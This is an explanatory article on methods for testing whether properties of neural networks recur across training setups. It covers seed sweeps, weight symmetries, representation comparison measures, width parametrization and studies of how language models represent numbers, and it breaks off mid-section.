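# How to test whether a property of neural networks is universal or specific to one training setup

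## What counts as a universal property of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the function does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody designs the steps a trained network uses to get from input to output, but researchers who examine them sometimes find recognizable structure, such as a unit that responds to curved edges or a group of units that together carry out a piece of arithmetic. Such a property is universal if it recurs across networks from different training runs, and setup-specific if it disappears or changes when some part of the training changes.

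### Networks, training setups and representations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into a new list, and each unit (or neuron) in the layer computes one number in the new list. The unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the number of units in a layer is its width. A network's architecture is the number and type of its layers and how they are connected. Language models usually use the transformer architecture, which also has attention steps that pass information between positions in a text.

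Training starts from random weights, which an optimizer then changes in many small steps, computing each step from the network's errors on a batch of examples. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. The training setup is everything the experimenter fixes beforehand: the seed, data, architecture, width, optimizer and optimizer settings. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and note that all of it is explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight and activation during training. An experimenter can therefore repeat a training run with only one part of the setup changed.

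To compare the internal activations of two networks, researchers usually feed both the same inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. With N inputs and D units, this gives a table of N rows and D columns called the representation matrix. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's activations over all inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) start from this matrix in their survey of comparison methods, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. The rows of the two matrices correspond because the inputs are the same, but the columns do not, since unit 7 in one network has no inherent relation to unit 7 in another. The layers may also differ in width.

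### A claim in three parts

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) defines a universal feature as one that reliably forms across different models and tasks. This definition doesn't specify which models and tasks, or how to decide whether a feature in one network is the same as a feature in another. A claim of universality can be tested only if it names a property, a range of training setups, and a criterion for counting instances of the property in different networks as the same.

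Curve detectors are units in image-recognition networks that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. A complete claim about their universality might be that every network that learns to classify photographs, whatever its seed and architecture, has such units in its early layers, where a unit qualifies if it responds to artificial curves near one orientation and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. The claim would be false if it also covered networks that read text. It would also be false if the criterion required identical weights, but for reasons unrelated to curves. A property can also be universal across seeds and specific to one optimizer. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of language models for program code, criticizes most of the literature for treating universality as a single yes-or-no question, although the answer differs between its separate axes.

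### Why weights do not compare directly

Directly comparing the weights of two networks fails as a test of universality. A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units is enough to show why.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) | ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) |
| Hidden unit 2 | ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) |
| Output | 2 × unit 1 + 5 × unit 2 | 5 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 |
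| Input (1, 1) | activations (3, 2), output 16 | activations (2, 3), output 16 |
| Input (1, −1) | activations (0, 4), output 20 | activations (4, 0), output 20 |

Network B is network A with its hidden units in the other order. The two compute the same function, but their hidden weight matrices differ in every entry, since the rows are (1, 2) and (3, −1) in A and (3, −1) and (1, 2) in B. Averaging the two sets of weights gives a third network, which outputs 10.5 for the input (1, −1), while A and B both output 20. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) credits Hecht-Nielsen with observing in 1990 that hidden units can be reordered in this way. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the number of equivalent orderings is the product of the factorials of the layer widths. Two hidden layers of ten units each therefore have about 13 trillion equivalent orderings.

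*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a symmetry as a change g of the weights θ for which f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all θ and every input x. One example is reordering the hidden units within a layer. Another is scaling. According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's output.

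A rotation of coordinates goes further, because it mixes units together. Each row of the representation matrix can be treated as a point in space, one per input, and a rotation turns all the points about the origin. In network A the two inputs sit at (3, 2) and (0, 4). After a turn of 45 degrees they sit at about (0.71, 3.54) and (−2.83, 2.83). The distance between them is still about 3.6, and all angles are unchanged. But each new column mixes both old units, so a researcher reading the columns one at a time would find different units.

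Whether a network can keep the same function after such a turn depends on what follows the turn. Network A cannot, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and would set the −2.83 to zero. A purely linear network always can, because the next layer's weights can undo the turn. Transformers come close to the linear case in one place, the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its result. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, counts rotations of the residual stream among the symmetries of a small transformer, provided that the rescaling constants of its normalization steps are first merged into the neighboring weights.

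### Levels of agreement

Two networks can agree at several levels. They can give the same outputs for the same inputs, or share summary statistics, such as the average activation in a layer. Their representations can match up to a transformation, such as a rotation that carries one representation matrix onto the other. Their individual features can match, so that a unit or direction in one network has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs. They can also share a mechanism, the steps by which the weights turn an input into an output. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. For example, scaling up a ReLU unit tenfold, as described above, changes the average activation but not the outputs, and rotating a representation preserves its geometry but mixes the activations of individual units.

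Networks with the same outputs can have very different hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two linear layers, where the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ preserves the output but changes the hidden layer. On a task that places items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that made the items' hidden representations form the outline of an elephant while keeping the outputs optimal. Their analysis implies that training need not produce such arbitrary representations. Solutions with the smallest possible weights all have the same pairwise similarities between the hidden representations of inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights, though not in the inputs, also pushes a network toward representations that reflect the task.

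The step to mechanism is harder to judge, and a dispute over modular addition shows why. The task is addition on a clock face: with twelve hours, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do it with 59 hours. Two of their networks, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, both learned to place the numbers on circles, so that the number a has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) for some fixed angle w. From there Zhong and colleagues read two different algorithms:

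- In the "Clock", the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. Its score for a candidate answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right sum.
- In the "Pizza", the network averages the two points and determines which slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. The score has an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On a twelve-hour face the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, which belongs to no slice. Several circles in parallel make up for the blind spots.

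Distance irrelevance measures the difference between the two networks. It is near 0 when the score of the right answer depends only on a − b, and near 1 when a − b hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reached the opposite conclusion, partly from the same two networks. They grouped the first-layer units that share a frequency and examined the shape traced by their joint activations (before ReLU) over all pairs of numbers. In both networks, two dimensions held more than 99% of the variance, and the shape was the same flat disc. The dependence on a − b, which was supposed to distinguish the Pizza network, also appeared in the Clock network's units. Across 703 trained networks of four architectures, the two attention types were almost indistinguishable.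 An architecture that receives the two numbers side by side produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which they count in the same family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. This is a generous criterion, because a projection discards information, and anyone who requires a reversible transformation will call the torus a different representation.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds that Clock and Pizza networks share one abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this kind of agreement weak universality, meaning that the algorithm recurs but its internal encoding may differ. Much of the disagreement over modular addition is therefore about the third part of the claim, the criterion.

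### False matches and false differences

Any test of universality can miss a real match or report a false one. In a false match, the networks look alike because of the measure or the inputs they share. Klabunde and colleagues relay an extreme case from the literature, in which a measure treats two representations as equal whenever an invertible linear map carries one onto the other. With 100 inputs and 512 units, such a map exists between practically any two matrices, including those of a trained network and a random one, which gives them a perfect score. Shared inputs can make different features look the same. Olah and colleagues imagine a detector of fur texture in one network and a detector of dog bodies in another, which would be highly correlated on ordinary photographs. Models can also match only because they descend from a common parent.

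Different coordinates or noise can make a universal property look specific to one training setup. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of directions for describing activations, on one network and applied it to another trained from a different seed. Its reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the same dictionary came within 0.025 of the share of variance it explained in its own network. McCann tested only a transformer with about 104,000 parameters and nine seeds of Pythia-70m, an openly released language model, so it is uncertain whether one rotation would work as well in a large model. Noise can mislead even when the coordinates are aligned. With only one network of each architecture, there is no way to tell whether a difference comes from the architecture or the seed.

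A criterion that allows only reordering of units when comparing networks will report many false differences. Widening it to allow rotations, and then all invertible linear maps, removes some of these at each step but tends to add false matches.

### Origins of the question

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) studied this question by training four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' final accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. The researchers then reordered the units of one network to match those of another. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, while others had none, with best correlations of about 0.3. Groups of units often spanned the same subspace in different networks even though the individual units differed, as would happen under a local rotation.

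In 2020, Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a bolder hypothesis under the name "universality", that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known vision architectures, along with units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. Better evidence, they wrote, would show that the same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them. If the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models individually.

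Simon and colleagues review considerable evidence that representations resemble one another across seeds, widths, architectures and even types of data, but they still list universality among ten open directions for the field. They think the main difficulty is methodological, because the available measures compare different aspects of a representation's geometry, and nobody has established which of them stay stable when the training changes or how wide a range of training setups the convergence covers.

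## Repeating the same training with new random seeds

Changing only the seed is the smallest change an experimenter can make to a training setup. In a seed sweep, the experimenter repeats the training several times with different seeds and checks every network for the property. If some networks lack it, the property depends on chance, and a claim about other architectures would be premature. The sweep also measures how much networks differ when only the seed changes, which is a necessary baseline for any later comparison, such as between two widths.

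### What the seed changes

Depending on the code, a seed may control dropout, which switches off random units during training, as well as the starting weights and the data order. The software behind the Pythia language models uses the seed to shuffle documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) notes that two runs with different seeds therefore see different sequences, not just the same ones in another order. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that read both images and text, describes a seed that set the starting weights and dropout but was never passed to the code that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group saw the same batches in the same order, so the reported spread doesn't include variation from data order.

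Reusing a seed does not hold chance constant across networks of different sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the starting weights one seed produces at two sizes have no meaningful relation to each other.

An experimenter can separate the effects of starting weights and data order by giving each its own seed, then fixing one and varying the other. A fuller design is to train one network for every pairing of the two seeds. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used five seeds for the weights and three for the data order. Both affected accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input to a similar degree, but neither affected accuracy on inputs like the training data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used Pythia runs that vary only one of the two, and found that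 data order may matter somewhat more for how much each type of text contributes to learning.

### Runs, checkpoints and test inputs

For a claim about a training setup, a replicate is a complete and independent training run. Testing one network on ten thousand images instead of one hundred describes that network more precisely, but doesn't show what another seed would have produced. Comparing checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from one run doesn't show this either, because they share their starting weights and most of their training history.

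*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows how little a second checkpoint from the same training run adds. Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers, differing only in seed, on statements about distances, angles and areas among 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each model, training it further on the narrower task of computing the angle between two line segments that join cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two. For 266 of the seeds, they also fine-tuned from an earlier checkpoint, and across seeds the resulting test scores correlated at 0.84 with those from the final checkpoint.

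Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained network are not independent replicates of pretraining. Yang and Park fine-tuned networks from 43 random pretraining seeds, ten times each. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.036 between pretraining seeds and 0.021 among fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained network, so the pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variance. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 430 runs estimate the average score about as precisely as 430 / (1 + 9 × 0.74), or 56, independent runs would.

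Scores can still vary about as much between checkpoints as between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a language model with 3 billion parameters (weights) benefits from first training on artificial bracket sequences. The average benchmark score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points over three seeds, a difference of at most 0.2 points, which is well below the checkpoint standard deviation of 0.5. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have suggested either that the bracket sequences helped with grammar or that they didn't.

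### How far language models differ between seeds

PolyPythias is the most detailed public seed sweep of this kind. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine seeds to the existing Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The 45 new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints, but a claim about any one size can be tested on only ten replicates.

Most measurements were stable across seeds. Among networks of the same size, three measures followed nearly the same course in almost every run: benchmark accuracy, the amount of linguistic information (such as parts of speech) that a simple classifier could read from the activations, and the rate at which representations changed from one checkpoint to the next. These results show that the networks learn on a similar schedule, but not that they arrive at the same representation, because none of the measures directly compares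 the representations of two seeds. Runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. The early peak may be an artifact of the networks all choosing the same wrong default answer.

Two runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers. Their training loss, the error that the optimizer minimizes, spiked, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Van der Wal and colleagues summarized the weights at each checkpoint with a few statistics and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in sequence, while the two outliers returned to earlier ones. The outliers departed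 from the normal sequence long before their scores dropped, but predicting final performance from the sequence required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it gives little early warning. A researcher who had trained only five of the ten networks of this size would have had a 22% chance of missing both outliers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions themselves. At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. They measured the gap between two seeds' probabilities, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree exactly. If one network splits its probability 50–50 between two words and the other splits it 90–10, the divergence is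 about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Averaged over 4,662 tokens and pairs of seeds, it passed through four phases:

- Until about step 16, every network gives almost equal probability to all tokens, and the divergence hardly changes.
- From step 16 to 256, the networks learn how common each token is, mostly ignoring context, and their predictions quickly become more alike.
- From step 256 to about 2,000, they start to use context, each in a different way, and their predictions quickly move apart.
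- After step 2,000, the predictions slowly come together again.

The networks' predictions improved throughout training, even in the third phase, when they became less alike. Size mattered most in the fourth phase. Larger networks became similar faster, while the smallest ended training about as different from each other as they had begun. Networks trained from different seeds made similar predictions for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare tokens differed more at the end of training than at the start.

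The last phase begins when networks form induction heads, attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training. But van der Wal and colleagues report that the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps, also stops rising at about step 2,000, so we can't identify the cause from the timing alone. Fehlauer and colleagues also used only five seeds per model size, and their 410-million-parameter networks include seed 3, one of the two outliers.

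Seed variation also affects comparisons of larger models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On two tasks that require finding facts in documents, they varied by 8 and 9 points. Substantial variation remained when he fixed the data order and changed only the starting weights. The range of eight draws from a bell curve averages about 2.8 standard deviations, so a 4-point range suggests a standard deviation near 1.4 points. Two equally good architectures, each trained once, would typically differ by about 2 points on LAMBADA by chance.

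Runs with similar scores can still answer individual questions differently. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds. On BoolQ, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. The paper's example of larger disagreement, on a paraphrase test called MRPC, contains an error. It reports an average accuracy of 90% but says that pairs of runs were both right on only 52% of items, when two runs that are each right 90% of the time must both be right on at least 80%.

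### Separating starting weights from data order

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured the two sources of chance separately, using language models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens of text. They trained five networks varying both the starting weights and the data order, five varying only the starting weights, and five varying only the data order. Their training software is deterministic to the last bit, so random hardware errors do not add to the spread.

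A run's loss is an average plus the effects of its starting weights, its data order, and the particular pairing of the two. These three effects have variances a, b and c, respectively.

| What varied | Standard deviation of the loss | Variance (× 10⁻⁵) | Made up of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0082 | 6.7 | a + b + c |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 | 5.8 | a + c |
| Data order only | 0.0072 | 5.2 | b + c |

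If the two sources were independent and their effects added, c would be zero and the last two variances would sum to the first. They sum to 11.0, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.0105, but the measured standard deviation is 0.0082. Taken at face value, the excess gives c = 4.3, so the pairing would account for more than 60% of the variance. That would fit earlier work, cited by Kim and colleagues, in which a small disturbance early in training was enough to produce most of the final spread.

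Five runs per condition are too few to support this reading. If the losses follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the first standard deviation runs from 0.0049 to 0.0236, which includes 0.0105. With two groups of five, the standard deviations would need to differ by a factor of about three for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Estimating one standard deviation to within 10% would take about 200 runs. The experiment does show that either source alone can change the loss, by an amount broadly similar to the change from both together, but it can't show which source has the larger effect or whether their effects add.

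Yang and Park provide better evidence that the pairing has an effect. They paired the starting weights from each of ten seeds with the data orders from the same ten. A seed's original score did not predict how its starting weights would do with other data orders (correlation −0.12), or how its data order would do with other starting weights (0.02). The best new pairing scored 0.36, although the two seeds it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25. With only one run per pairing, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the pairing from leftover noise, but it does not support the idea that some starting weights do well whatever the data order. A property that recurs across ten sets of starting weights under one data order may therefore still depend on that order.

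### What "it appeared in every seed" establishes

Suppose a fraction p of all possible seeds would produce a network without the property. The chance that n independent runs all produce networks with the property is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If all n runs do show the property, we can rule out values of p above this one at the 95% level.

| Runs, all with the property | 95% upper bound on the exception rate |
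|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if all five seeds tested show a property, almost half of all seeds could still lack it, at 95% confidence. With ten runs, the upper bound on the share of seeds that lack the property is 26% if there are no exceptions and 39% if there is one. Excluding a run because its training "failed" can hide an exception, so the experimenter should set the criteria for exclusion before the sweep. A sparse autoencoder also has its own random seed, so a feature missing from its dictionary may still be present in the network.

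The formula assumes independent runs. Yang and Park trained some networks on text that never related the Americas to the rest of the world, and added the missing relations only during fine-tuning. None of the 25 fine-tuning runs passed their threshold on the mixed test, and they report the corresponding upper bound of 11% on the pass rate. But the 25 runs combine five base networks with five fine-tuning seeds each. If the base network largely decides the outcome, as it did in their other experiments, the effective number of replicates is closer to five and the bound is closer to 45%.

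### When runs split into distinct outcomes

An average score describes a typical network only if the runs cluster around it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen found that versions of the language model BERT with similar test set performance varied widely in how they generalized.

Zhao and colleagues trained enough networks to see the distribution of outcomes. One of their tasks was turning English statements into questions. For "the dog that has barked is asleep", the correct rule moves the main verb, "is", to the front. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "has". The question examples in the training data fit both rules, but the rules gave different answers on the test sentences, so a network that had learned the correct rule would score 100% and one that had learned the crude rule would score 0%. With one mixture of training data and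 80 seeds, three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If 56 of the 80 six-layer networks had scored 100% and the other 24 had scored 0%, their average would also have been 70%, although none of them would have scored near 70%.

The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the probability given to the correct answer, so it was not an artifact of counting answers as right or wrong. They checked it with Hartigan's dip test, which finds the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. Training loss had one smooth peak across seeds, so it did not reveal the split. They also found two clusters across 80 runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a released language model, on multiple-choice questions. Those runs are weaker replicates because they shared most of their starting weights, as Zhao and colleagues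 randomized only the last attention layer and the output layer before training the model further. The lower cluster had also mainly failed to learn the answer format, which is different from lacking the knowledge.

A small sweep can easily miss a rare outcome. If one run in ten learns a different rule, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all learn the common one. In Yang and Park's 278 networks, final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 networks reached 0.30. At that rate, a researcher with five seeds would have a 76% chance of seeing no network that accurate and might conclude that the architecture cannot learn the task.

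When some seeds show a property and others don't, they may differ only in when they acquire it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes and found that certain abilities appear abruptly, at random points in training, when a network learns the attention pattern that the task requires. A network without the property at the last checkpoint might have acquired it with more training, so a sweep should record both whether and when the property appears in each run.

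## Changing width, architecture and optimizer

A property that recurs across seeds may still depend on a choice the experimenter made, such as the layer width or the optimizer. Testing this takes more planning than a seed sweep, because a learning rate that suits one architecture may not suit another, and a change that strengthens a property in one architecture may weaken it in another.

### Choosing which combinations to train

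In a one-factor-at-a-time design, the experimenter starts from a reference setup and changes one part in each comparison. A factorial design includes every combination of the chosen settings, and each combination is called a cell. With two widths, two architectures and two optimizers, the one-factor design has four cells (the reference and three variants) and the factorial design has eight.

The factorial design estimates each factor's effect more precisely with the same number of runs. Eight runs allow two per cell in the one-factor design, so the experimenter estimates the optimizer's effect by comparing two runs with two others. In the factorial design, four of the eight runs use each optimizer, so the comparison is four against four. The factorial design can also detect an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. The one-factor design can't, because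 it never changes two factors together. But with only one run per cell, an interaction is hard to tell from seed variation, so the factorial design still needs replicates.

Some combinations of architecture and optimizer may be impossible to test. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared three optimizers on image classifiers but only two on language models, because plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not train GPT-style networks effectively in their setting.

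### What to hold equal

The data is the easiest part to match, since every setup can receive the same examples in the same order. But two architectures trained for the same number of steps usually use different amounts of compute and finish with different losses, so the experimenter has to choose whether to match steps, compute or loss. Matching steps shows what each setup learns from the same examples, and matching compute shows what each learns with the same amount of compute. Matching loss shows whether two networks that do the task equally well also represent it in the same way. Matching loss matters most for a claim of universality, because a slower setup may acquire the property later. Saving checkpoints throughout training allows comparisons at both equal steps and equal loss.

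The learning rate needs retuning for every combination of width, architecture and optimizer. Otherwise, a difference between two optimizers may arise only because the shared rate suited one of them better. Ruan and colleagues held the architecture, data and training budget fixed and used the same search procedure to tune the learning rate and its schedule separately for each optimizer, so their claim is about each optimizer at its best rate. The experimenter should choose that rate by validation loss and not by the property under study, because tuning on the property could create the result.

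### Comparing networks of different widths

Another problem with a width sweep is that the same learning rate has a larger effect in a wide layer than in a narrow one. A unit in a layer of width n adds up about n incoming activations, each multiplied by a weight. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Starting weights of size about 1/√n therefore keep the sum near 1 at any width. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up. If the incoming activations are near 1 and one step raises every weight by 0.001, the sum rises by 0.1 at width 100 and by 10 at width 10,000.

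Lowering the learning rate throughout the network prevents this, but in very wide networks the hidden representations then barely move from their random starting values. A feature that forms at width 100 but not at width 10,000 may have disappeared because of how the learning rate was scaled. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the standard scheme has no infinite-width limit in which the network learns features and its outputs stay finite. It proposes the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which lets every weight matrix change as much as it can without making activations or outputs blow up. According to *Tensor Programs VI* (2023), μP sets the starting weights and learning rate of each matrix based on width, and settings tuned at one width then remain stable at larger ones. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) derives a more general version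 from a single rule for all layers, and notes that most deep learning systems at the time still used the standard scheme.

With a parametrization of this kind, networks of different widths can behave very similarly. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports experiments on vision and language tasks in which no training example repeats. On CIFAR-5m, a set of small images, networks of practical widths had nearly the same loss curves. Their internal representations also agreed, as measured by the distribution of values entering the units and by feature kernels, which are tables of how similarly a layer responds to each pair of inputs. These tables are the same size at every width, so they can be compared without matching units. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, and on language modeling, the loss curves agreed early in training, which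 is weaker support for a claim about fully trained language models. A width sweep also needs several seeds at each width.

### How language models represent numbers

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study a property that looks universal under one criterion and setup-specific under another. They trained language models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text and examined how the models represent the integers from 0 to 999. Each integer is a single token with an embedding, a learned list of 1,024 numbers that the network uses as its input for that token.

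Their first criterion is a Fourier spike. The Fourier transform of the embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(N − 1) is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn),

and its squared length at ν = 1/T is large when part of the embedding repeats every T numbers. The second criterion is whether a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings, can read off n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10 this is the last digit. They score the probe with Cohen's κ, which is (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T) in percent, so chance is 0 and perfect classification is 100. A κ of 85.4 for the last digit means about 87% accuracy.

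The number embeddings of every system tested had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The systems included released transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and older methods that compute word vectors without a language model. Replacing each embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in the training text still produced the spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The spikes are therefore universal across the systems tested, but they do not show that any system learned more about numbers than how common each one is.

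On the probe, the transformer scored 96 for mod 2 and 85 for mod 10. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, scored 95 and 78. The raw counts and an LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, scored at chance on the same data, even though the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

### Why a spike does not guarantee a readable remainder

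The reason is that a spike measures only how far apart the averages of the groups are. For even and odd numbers, suppose each embedding is a single value, e(n) = A × (n mod 2) + B × ⌊n/2⌋, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. The numbers 0 to 9 then have these embeddings:

| | Even numbers | Odd numbers | Best single cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 100% correct |
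| A = 1, B = 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1, 11, 21, 31, 41 | 60% correct |

In both rows the average odd number lies exactly 1 above the average even number, and the power at period 2 is 2.5. In the second row, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so no single cut separates them. With 1,000 numbers, the best cut would classify 50.1% of them correctly. Fu and colleagues prove that, for any period T, the spike can be arbitrarily large while every linear classifier stays arbitrarily close to chance.

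Their converse claim, that no linear probe can beat chance without power at period T and its harmonics, is too strong. For example, if the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 have the values −3, 1, 1 and 1, while the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 have the values 3, −1, −1 and −1, both groups average zero, so there is no spike. A cut at zero still classifies six of the eight numbers correctly. The claim does hold for logistic regression, the probe they used, because its best fit ignores the embedding when the groups have equal averages and sizes. It also holds for perfect separation, which requires different averages.

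In the trained networks, the relevant quantity is the distance between group averages divided by the scatter within groups, measured along the direction where this ratio is largest. The ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM's scatter was very uneven across directions and obscured the periodic signal.

### Finding which part of the setup matters

The LSTM differs from the transformer in many ways besides its recurrence. It had 101 million parameters outside the embeddings, compared with the transformer's 189 million, and it lacked normalization steps and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Comparing two named architectures therefore changes many parts at once. When Fu and colleagues added only residual connections to the LSTM, its score rose from chance to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10. The missing residual connections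 explain much of the failure, though the transformer still scored higher for mod 10.

They also varied the data alone, keeping the transformer and the optimizer fixed. Some changes limited how many numbers could interact within a segment of text, and others shortened the context available to the network. "Swapped" numbers came from other documents in their original order, which broke their link to the surrounding words. "Resampled" numbers were drawn independently at random, preserving only how common each number is.

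| Change to the training data | Mod-10 score (κ) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| At most 1 number per segment | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled | Chance |

All ten conditions produced nearly the same spikes, but the readable remainder depends on the words around a number, other numbers nearby and longer context. The experiment can't separate these contributions because the changes overlap. For example, limiting the context to two tokens also prevents most numbers from interacting.

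Fu and colleagues found that the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 were readable in all eight released models they tested, which ranged from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, with scores above 98. The remainder mod 7 was near chance in seven of the models but scored 84.4 in DeepSeek-V3, the largest. DeepSeek-V3 also differs from the others in data and architecture, so size may not be the cause. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues likewise describe number representations as almost perfectly universal across families of language models. The LSTM shows a limit to that claim that a survey of successful modern models would be unlikely to reveal.

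### When the optimizer's effect depends on the architecture

Fu and colleagues also trained each of three architectures with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Muon treats the gradient of a whole layer as a matrix, breaks it into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets all the nonzero strengths to 1. If a gradient has strengths of 10 and 0.1, SGD moves a hundred times as far along the stronger direction, while Muon moves equally far along both.

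The mod-10 scores show an interaction. Mamba-2 is another modern recurrent network.

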